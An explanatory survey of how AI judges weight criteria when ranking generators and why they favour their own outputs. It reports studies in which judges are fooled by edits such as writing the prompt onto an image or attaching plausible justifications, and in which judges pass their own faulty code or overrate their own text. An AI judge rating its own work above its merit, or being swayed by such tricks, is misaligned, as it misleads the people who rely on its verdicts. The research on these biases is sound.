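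A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result then depends on which models take part. With only A and B in the ranking, equal weights give B 0.67 and A 0.33. Adding a poor model, D, which scores 7, 2 and 0, widens the range for realism and appearance, so A's deficits on those criteria shrink. A rises to 0.82 while B stays at 0.67, so A overtakes B even though D itself comes last.

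Another remedy is to ignore the size of the differences and use only the order of the models on each criterion. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examine this approach with tools from social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes into a decision. They treat each criterion as a voter that ranks the models. On formal logic, one of 57 subjects in their text-only data, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two criteria to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one, so majority voting gives no ranking. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids the cycles, but then adding a model can reverse the order of two others, which happened in 44 subjects.

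One advantage of ranks is that a model can't make up for many mediocre results with a few very high scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. The median was 22 tasks when the benchmark ranked models by their average share of wins, and 13 when it used the average score.

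A weighted sum of scores on a fixed scale avoids both cycles and interference from other models if every comparison uses the same weights. *RubricRM* sets new weights for each pair of images, so cycles become possible again. If the weights stress accuracy when A is compared with B, and appearance in the other two comparisons, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though C can't come first under any single set of weights.

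Overlapping criteria also add hidden weight to whatever they measure. Suppose a benchmark has four equally weighted criteria, two of which measure nearly the same kind of accuracy. A scores 9 on both accuracy criteria and averages 6 on the other two, while B scores 7 on both and averages 8 on the others, so they tie at 7.5. If a third accuracy criterion is added and each model's accuracy score stays the same, A leads by 7.8 to 7.4. Accuracy's share of the total weight has risen from 1/2 to 3/5, although the designers may think they have weighted everything equally.

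*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) includes a simple correction among its methods for ranking models on many tasks. It gives each group of related tasks the same total weight, split equally among the tasks in the group. The three accuracy criteria would then get 1/9 each, and B would again lead, 7.67 to 7.0. VISTAR's levels, described in the previous section, similarly fix the total weight for each group.

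Real criteria often overlap only partly, so there may be no clear groups. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead places tasks in a space where similar tasks are close together and share some of their weight. Every task must keep some weight, nearly identical tasks must get nearly identical weights, and adding a near-copy of one task must leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged. The paper proves that such weights can be constructed in Euclidean space. It also shows that a stricter rule, which makes near-copies add up to the weight of the original task, can give two almost identical tasks very different weights when combined with symmetry. The method replaces a judgment about how important the tasks are with one about how similar they are.

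### The most that self-chosen weights can gain

Even if a judge could choose the weights that favoured it most, the scores would limit how much it could gain. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting is a way to calculate that limit. It comes from research on composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one index for ranking countries or organisations. Melyn and Moesen introduced the method in 1991 to compare countries' economic performance, giving each country the weights that favour it most.

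Cherchye and colleagues set out the calculation. If y(c, i) is the value of country c on indicator i, the score of country c is

I(c) = max Σ wᵢ × y(c, i)

subject to Σ wᵢ × y(j, i) ≤ 1 for every country j, and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every indicator

No country may score above 1 under the weights chosen for country c, but the weights don't have to add up to 1. A country scores 1 if some set of weights puts it first or joint first. A score of 0.9 means that even with the most favourable weights, the country gets only 90% of the leader's score. Changing the units has no effect, because the weights adjust to compensate.

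The method is meant to be fair when experts disagree about the weights. Cherchye and colleagues take a country's strengths as evidence of its priorities, and point out that no country can then blame a poor result on unfair weights. The argument about priorities doesn't carry over well to image generators, because a model may make beautiful but inaccurate pictures even if nobody wanted that. The calculation still works as an upper bound either way.

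A and B both score 1, A with all the weight on accuracy and B with all the weight on appearance. C does best with 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on appearance. With those weights, C gets 7.6 and A and B both get 7.8, so C's benefit-of-the-doubt score is 7.6/7.8 = 0.97.

A model's possible gain is this score minus its share of the leader's score under weights that someone else chose. With the WISE weights, B gets 7.2/8.1 = 0.89 of A's score, so choosing its own weights could add at most 0.11. C gets 0.93 and could add about 0.05. B's gain would move it from third place to first, but C's would not be enough to reach first place. These limits cover only the choice of weights, so a judge that also gave its own pictures higher scores could exceed them.

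The bound is often loose, because a model that is best on a single criterion can reach 1 by ignoring the others. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that many countries reach the maximum this way, and recommend limiting the weights in ways that experts can agree on. In an index of technological achievement, South Korea and Singapore both scored 100% with unrestricted weights. Cherchye and colleagues then required the ratio between any two indicators' contributions to the score to be within 25% of the ratio experts had given. South Korea's score fell to 18% and Singapore's to 9%.

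A minimum weight for every criterion would have a similar effect on A and B. If each criterion must have at least 0.3, accuracy can have at most 0.4, and A loses 7.2 to 7.6 even with its best weights. Any minimum above 0.25 guarantees that B wins. Such limits reduce what a judge can gain from choosing the weights, but the people who set the limits may be choosing the winner.

According to *Tricks with the BoD model* (2020), the OECD recommended the method in 2008 as one of four statistical models for building such indices. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) applies it to how efficiently organisations use AI tokens and includes an equally weighted score for comparison.

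Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, express the limit as a rank instead of a score. They used the OECD Better Life Index, which rates 36 countries on eleven aspects of life, and calculated the best rank each country could reach if the weights most favourable to it were applied to all 36. This resembles a benchmark in which the judge sets the weights for all the models. In a benefit-of-the-doubt index, each country's published score is instead based on its own weights.

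In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some choice of weights. Poland could climb from 26th under equal weights to first, with two thirds of the weight on safety and one third on education. Germany could also come first, but only with the weight spread over six aspects, and then by just 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Chile was relatively weak on every aspect and could rise only from 34th to 21st. On average, a country's best weights were zero for about eight of the eleven aspects. Lorenz and colleagues suggest a minimum weight for each aspect if the index is supposed to reflect all of them.

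### Two rankings under different weights

The upper bound describes the worst case, and less extreme changes may hardly matter. Niu and colleagues tested whether their choice of weights determined the WISE ranking. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score 13 image generators, and compared the ranking under the original weights for consistency, realism and aesthetic quality with the rankings under two alternatives, 0.5/0.3/0.2 and 0.4/0.4/0.2. Each alternative ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the original, where 1 means the same order. Only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion XL, which both scored 0.36 under the original weights, changed places. UniWorld-V1 and FLUX.1-dev, in second and third place, were 0.01 apart under the original weights and tied under 0.4/0.4/0.2.

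These alternatives are the second and third rows of the table for A and B. The first cut A's lead to 0.1 and the second put B ahead, so the changes were large enough to change a ranking. The WISE generators seem to have had few trade-offs like the one between A and B. As weight moved away from consistency, the score of the top generator, Qwen-Image, rose from 0.50 to 0.53, while that of the bottom one, Janus-1.3B, fell from 0.20 to 0.18. Qwen-Image was better both at following the prompt and on the other criteria, so the new weights widened the gap.

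This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the exact weights, but weaker evidence about close contests. Both alternatives still gave consistency at least as much weight as any other criterion. The correlation also covers both strong and weak generators, and a swap between any two neighbouring places affects it about equally. If first and second place had swapped instead of sixth and seventh, the correlation would have been about the same, but the benchmark would have had a different winner.

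In the Korean essay study, where people graded text, changing the weights did change the models' ranking. The rubric gave 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. When Park and Han recalculated the totals with the three dimensions weighted equally, two of the language models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swapped places. The table shows the scores on each dimension as percentages.

| Essays by | Content | Organisation | Expression | Original total | Three equal weights |
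| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 61.4 | 81.1 | 73.6 | 69.44 | 72.02 |
| Solar | 61.4 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 67.67 | 72.31 |
| Pupils | 50.4 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 53.44 | 53.51 |

Llama 3.1 and Solar were close to begin with. They were level on content, but Solar was 5.6 points better on organisation and Llama 3.1 was 4.7 points better on expression. The original rubric gave expression five times the weight of organisation, so Llama 3.1 came out ahead. Solar takes the lead once organisation has more than about 0.84 times the weight of expression.

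The swap shows that "equal weights" can mean different things. When Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally, rather than weighting the three dimensions equally, Llama 3.1 stayed ahead by 73.37 to 72.43. The swap doesn't show that Solar writes better essays, because each model contributed only six and a lead of 0.29 points is much smaller than the variation between essays.

The pupils came last under every weighting that Park and Han tried. They scored below all four language models on all three dimensions (content, organisation and expression), so no weights for those dimensions could have moved them up. But among the 16 criteria, the pupils had the highest average for creative content (4.44 out of 10, against 2.78 for the best language model) and for natural Korean phrasing. Enough weight on those two criteria would put the pupils first. However, the readers disagreed most about such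 qualities. The reliability of their average score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Putting that much weight on these criteria would therefore make the ranking depend on some of the least reliable scores.

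## Stated weights and the weights a judge applies

The examples in the previous section assumed that someone multiplies each criterion score by its weight and adds up the results. Many judges instead give the overall score or name the winner themselves. A VLM generates that verdict as text, so it need not match the weighted sum. Even if the prompt or the judge itself gives accuracy a weight of 0.7, the verdict may depend mostly on appearance. A judge's applied weights are the weights that best reproduce its overall verdicts.

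### Estimating the applied weights

Suppose a prompt gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and realism a weight of 0.3. The judge scores one image 9 for accuracy, 4 for realism and 6 overall. It scores another 4 for accuracy, 9 for realism and 7 overall. The stated weights would have given 7.5 and 5.5. If a and r are the applied weights, then

9a + 4r = 6 and 4a + 9r = 7

which gives a = 0.4 and r = 0.6. The judge treated realism as the more important criterion, despite the prompt.

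Two images are enough only if the judge applies the same weights every time. Real verdicts are noisier, so researchers fit a regression to many outputs:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + ε

Here o is the overall score, the f's are the criterion scores, the β's are the applied weights (before rescaling them to add up to 1) and ε is the residual. R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that the fitted weights account for. For pairwise verdicts, a logistic regression estimates the weights by predicting the probability that the judge picks the first output from the differences between the two outputs' scores on each criterion.

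*Autorubric* (2026) applies the method to human graders, inferring the points for each criterion in four exam questions from students' total marks. For three questions, the inferred weights were close to the rubric's intended 1 or 2 points, and R² was at least 0.985. For the fourth, R² was only 0.542, partly because graders had given 13 answers full marks without marking any criterion as met.

An AI judge's criterion scores often explain only part of the variation in its overall verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites R² values from earlier research that range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, even when the regression allows for interactions between criteria. At 0.10, the criterion scores explain only 10% of the variance in the verdicts. But a high R² doesn't show that a judge applied the stated weights. If a judge's verdict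 always equaled its style score, R² would be 1 even if the prompt gave style a weight of 0.1.

Correlated criteria make the estimated weights uncertain. If every image gets the same score for realism as for appearance, weights of 0.3 and 0.3 fit the verdicts exactly as well as 0.6 and 0. In less extreme cases, a correlation of r between two criteria multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as without the correlation, and at r = 0.99 it is 7.1 times as wide. Penalising large weights makes the estimates more stable by spreading weight across similar criteria, but the resulting split isn't necessarily the right one. Researchers can learn more by deliberately changing one quality of an output and seeing how the verdict changes.

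### From style to priorities

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested text-only judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They asked the judge for a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and for an overall preference, without giving it any weights. Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

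Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges favour style and completeness. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this because, as Feuer and colleagues acknowledge, the criteria also correlate with each other. Most models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could hardly have affected their ranking, whatever its weight.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They took the top-ranked model's answers, made them worse in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. One wrong fact is a smaller change than a new tone throughout, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed the errors, rather than noticing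 them and giving them little weight.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations in *JudgeProfile*, calling them perception and prioritisation. They gave 21 text judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, clarity and factual accuracy. They asked about each attribute separately and showed each pair in both orders. The main analysis covers 19 judges because the other two, both small models, chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time.

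When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all 19 rated the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent response rated the other one more insightful.

Agreement on individual attributes varied widely around that average. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 96.2% of the time about which answer was more verbose, but only 66.4% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.3% about which was more factually accurate. The average also includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same response in both answer orders, about 22% of the total. With a single order, over all pairs of answers, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%).

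Cao and colleagues measured each judge's priorities by fitting a logistic regression to its verdicts. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609. Noise in the estimates would have lowered the average only to 0.944 if the judges had identical priorities, so most of the difference is real. Each judge's weights were also nearly the same when estimated from separate halves of the data. The differences remained when all the regressions used the majority's attribute judgments, with an average correlation of 0.575. Priorities differed even within one model family, with Gemma-4-31B weighting following instructions above correctness and Gemma-3-27B weighting empathy above correctness.

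How a judge perceives attributes seems to matter at least as much as how it weights them. A judge's own attribute judgments and weights predicted 82.2% of its verdicts on average. Substituting another judge's weights reduced this to 79.9%, and substituting another judge's attribute judgments reduced it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues caution that the two substitutions aren't equal in size, so the gap doesn't measure how much attribute judgments and weights each affect verdicts.

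They also tested whether a written rubric changes the weights a judge applies. For each of four judges, they wrote rubrics from the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels (preferences recorded by people or other models, and answers from benchmarks). All four judges became more accurate. The applied weights moved towards the target weights for three judges but away from them for the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The rubrics named attributes without giving numbers, so it is unclear how closely a judge would follow an instruction to give accuracy a weight of 0.7.

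### The halo effect

A judge's overall verdict can influence its criterion scores, although a regression treats those scores as the reasons for the verdict. In the halo effect, a judge forms one overall impression, which affects every criterion score. The 0.999 correlation for style could arise this way, if judges gave high style scores to answers they already preferred.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for this effect in an audit of 12 judges and 2,377 school essays. The main test used 977 Portuguese essays, which the judges scored on five competencies. The raw correlations between a judge's five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. Sunkavalli warns that such correlations don't prove a halo, because students who write well tend to do well on several competencies.

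The audit therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If a judge's scores still rise and fall together after subtracting the predictions, that suggests a halo. The correlation between these remainders averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

It is unclear whether this is worse in judges than in people. The original comparison used human scores for different essays, written in English, and the figure was near zero on one set and 0.26 on another. When the judges scored those English essays on the same traits, their median figure was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human figures rose because the second calculation fitted people and judges together. Because the figure depends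 so much on how it is calculated, it can't be compared between studies, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

Scoring each competency in a separate query, instead of all five at once, improved five of six cheaper judges and reduced the median halo among the six from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Judging images

A VLM judge doesn't always keep criteria separate, even when it is asked about each one in its own query. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 425 prompts with images, each with two responses. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details, making 1,425 judgments in total. On 315 prompts, different criteria favoured different responses. Xiong and colleagues then asked 25 VLMs to make the same judgments, also one criterion at a time.

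The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning prompts. These figures are low partly because one error on any criterion makes the whole prompt count as wrong. On open-ended prompts, o4-mini was right on about 70% of individual criteria, with an average of 3.3 criteria per prompt. If its errors were independent, that accuracy would leave about 30% of prompts fully correct.

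Another result gives better evidence that GPT-4o's verdict on one criterion influences its verdicts on others. On open-ended prompts where people saw a trade-off, it picked different winners for different criteria 66% of the time. A judge with 70% accuracy on each of three criteria and unrelated errors would do so 79% of the time. On reasoning prompts, GPT-4o did so 84% of the time, which gives no sign of such influence. Xiong and colleagues made the test harder than ordinary use by dropping pairs on which three strong judges agreed about the overall winner.

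Informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, can dominate a VLM's verdict. In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a VLM judges two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims that it appears on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, even though the same VLM correctly says that the name isn't visible when asked the question directly.

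To measure this bias, the researchers had GPT-4o label which of two answers was more informative, without giving it the image. On the test set from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Using GPT-4o for the labelling may exaggerate its own 59-point gap, but the gap was also 40.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. Length explains only part of GPT-4o's gap, which was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long.

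Overall accuracy hides the problem because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

The same work proposes a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, then merges them into one reference answer and compares the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% but required an extra query. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

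Explanations can also make a judge too lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 VLM judges 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plausible justification attached. Their rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The justifications made the judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right from wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when a justification was attached. Generic filler did not make the judges more lenient. In a ranking, the main risk is that models that explain their answers gain an advantage over models that don't.

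Edits to generated images can also mislead a judge. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made 500 images with DALL-E 3, many of them deliberately mismatched to the prompt. They edited the images without changing the scenes, then asked eight VLMs how well each image matched its prompt. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes.

| Judge | Original | Brighter | Prompt written on the image | Boxes around objects |
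| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the prompt on the image was the most reliable trick, raising the average score from every judge on every type of scene. The effects of other edits depended on the judge, and labelling the picture "Reference Image" slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores. About a third of the combinations of edit type and scene type failed to raise GPT-4o's average score.

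Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes barely helped. Black borders raised its scores by 10.4% without the warning and by 10.1% with it. Pairwise comparison didn't solve the problem either. In four of the five scene types, the original images won no more often than a second set made from the same prompts, but won more often after they were edited.

### Calculating the sum outside the model

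An obvious response is to collect only criterion scores from the judge and have a program apply the weights. This ensures that the arithmetic is correct, and it can improve the verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments, learned new weights from reference labels, and calculated the winners with a formula. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

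But the program can only use the scores it receives. Suppose a judge's accuracy score reflects 70% accuracy and 30% appearance. With the WISE weights of 0.7 for accuracy, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for appearance, the real weight of accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that of appearance is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31, about three times what the designers intended.

A leak of this size can change the winner. In the previous section, generator A scored 9, 6 and 6 on the three criteria and generator B scored 7, 7 and 9, so A won 8.1 to 7.2. With the leak, the judge reports accuracy scores of 8.1 for A and 7.6 for B, and B wins 7.62 to 7.47.

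A regression on the reported scores wouldn't reveal this problem. It would recover the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with an R² of 1, because the program used them. Detecting the problem requires a separate measure of accuracy, such as human ratings, or a test that changes an image's appearance and checks whether its accuracy score changes.

Changing the weights can correct the double counting that overlapping criteria cause, but not a bias that raises every criterion score by the same amount, because the overall score rises by that amount under any weights. A judge's preference for its own outputs could be such a bias.

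## Why a judge favours its own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Researchers have proposed that the judge finds its own text familiar, recognises it, prefers its style, or overlooks errors it also made as author. The effect on a weighted score depends partly on the cause. A judge that recognises its own work might raise every criterion score, while one that misses its own errors would mainly inflate the accuracy score. Some of the higher rating may be deserved, because the judge's outputs may be better. The first experiments below use text-only judges, and later ones cover captions and generated images.

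### Familiar text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token (a word or part of a word) to which it assigns high probability, so its outputs tend to be text that is probable under the model. If it also gives probable text higher scores when judging, it will favour its own outputs even with no information about who wrote them.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it, the perplexity is

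PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives the words of the caption "A dog sleeps" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.04, so the perplexity is 0.04^(−1/3) = 2.9. If the last word is "slumbers", with a probability of 0.005, the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had chosen each word from ten equally likely ones. The captions mean the same thing, but a judge that favours familiar text would score the first one higher.

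In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges overrate probable text. They subtracted human scores from the judge's scores and correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood, the sum in the formula above. For sentences that describe structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. It was stronger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense, since probable wording helps make a sentence fluent but doesn't make it relevant.

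The GPT-3.5 result is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't provide the model's likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. They found that GPT-3.5 overrated text to which Llama 2 assigned a high likelihood. They didn't test whether this bias leads to self-preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, linked self-preference to perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the judge. They used a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' responses, and grouped the pairs by how much the responses differed in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the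 bias comes from the text's familiarity, regardless of who wrote it.

This evidence is correlational, and it leaves out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, because its perplexities weren't available. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text but tended to underrate its own responses, so a preference for familiar text doesn't always produce self-preference.

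Later work suggests a smaller role for perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. Even −0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in preference. The judge's bias between languages also remained after controlling for the difference in perplexity.

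Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges pass outputs that fail a requirement. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, nine open judges passed their own faulty code 1.48 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. If familiarity alone explained this preference, the ratio should have been near 1. The ratios were near 1 for following instructions (0.94) and for medical answers (1.03), but these judges showed little self-preference on those tasks overall.

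If familiarity matters, judges should also like text from other models, which often train on similar data. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found this pattern, with a large shared preference for model-written text and no detectable extra preference for a model's own. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own outputs and nine disfavoured them. Familiarity alone would not explain this split, because it would push all 20 judges in the same direction.

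### Recognising its own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate queries, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

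Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the link between self-recognition and self-preference. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries, showed the same linear relationship. Training for recognition hadn't improved the summaries, since judges slightly preferred those from the original models. When the researchers swapped the author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary falsely labelled as their own on only one of the two news datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either.

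The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Training made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which pushes both scores away from 0.5 and could explain part of the correlation. Recognition was much weaker when a model saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 then rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it had written it, so recognition may matter less in benchmarks that score outputs separately.

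Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the same news summaries and got a different result. They took cases in which the judge's own summary was worse than a rival's, then replaced it with another model's summary that was also worse than the rival's. On one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average 49% probability of being better than the rival's, 18 percentage points less than it gave the replacements. The other three combinations of judge and dataset showed gaps of 20 to 23 points in the same direction. If recognition had caused favouritism, the judges should have rated their own summaries higher than the replacements. The samples were small, at 59 to 173 cases, and the researchers used GPT-5 to determine which summaries were worse.

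Pombal and colleagues found a link between recognition and self-preference in code. When a judge identified faulty code as its own, it passed that code 1.88 times as often as code from unrelated models, compared with 0.72 times when it didn't. For instruction following, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. The code result is consistent with recognition causing self-preference, but a judge could also both claim and pass code because it looks familiar.

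Labels can bias a judge even when it doesn't recognise its own outputs. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to prefer the name of whichever model they currently identify as. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels for the judge's own work and for others' work bias scores in opposite directions. Hiding the models' names removes this bias, but the judge can still respond to style.

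### Shared style and training data

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in a pair in the same style. It measured self-preference as the difference between the win rate a judge gave its own responses and the win rate a group of other models gave them. Rewriting in an attractive style reduced self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. A humorous style reduced it from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

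Style therefore seems to account for more than half of the effect in the Llama models and less in the Qwen model. But the experiment doesn't show how style affects the judge. Rewriting makes a response harder to recognise and changes its perplexity, so the result fits both earlier explanations. Rewriting may also have removed differences in content, although a comparison of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) suggested the meaning changed little.

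In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B went through the same post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. After training on one set of conversations, they had self-preferences of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions their developers had trained on different data. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that shared data makes both the models' responses and their judgments more alike. But post-training can't be the original source of the bias, because models already show it before that stage.

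*Beyond the Surface* also measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each token as it processes text, in two Llama models. Each model attended more to its own responses than the other model did. This doesn't establish a cause of self-preference, because both models also attended more to the better model's responses.

If shared data makes judgments more alike, a judge should also favour models from its own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found this preference in several languages. For most pairs of judge and related generator, and on most criteria, the judge favoured the related model more than human raters and six control judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour functionally similar models, so using a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence.

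Removing stylistic cues doesn't always reduce self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference. But when the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, which should have made the two styles match, both increased. The researchers suggest that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge prefers the one whose content it agrees with.

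### Making the same mistake twice

A model that misunderstands a question when it answers may misunderstand it again when it judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. When Qwen2.5-72B got a maths question wrong and its rival got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time. On both tasks, models that made fewer errors tended to choose their own answer more often in the cases where it was wrong.

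This pattern could arise without the judge favouring its own answer, because a hard question can make any wrong answer look plausible. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, compared with 34% for the replacements. That difference suggests a real preference, but it comes from only 20 problems. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers slightly less support than the replacements. Across all tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on difficult items. The results were similar when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

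A judge's blind spot can distort a ranking even if the judge treats the same mistake equally in every model's output. Other models' outputs contain only some of the mistakes that the judge makes as an author, so its own outputs gain more when it overlooks those mistakes.

Comparisons between models also need to account for how easy their errors are to detect. Pombal and colleagues found that stronger models' coding errors were harder to detect. Of the tests that GPT-5's code failed, 65% involved programs that the 12 judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. Yet on tests that both models' code had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Test difficulty can't explain that gap. GPT-5 may recognise its own code, or it may overlook its own particular mistakes, since two programs can fail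 the same test for different reasons.

If judges favour their own outputs because they overlook errors, more reasoning before the verdict should reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, with more self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on instruction following.

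### When the preference is deserved

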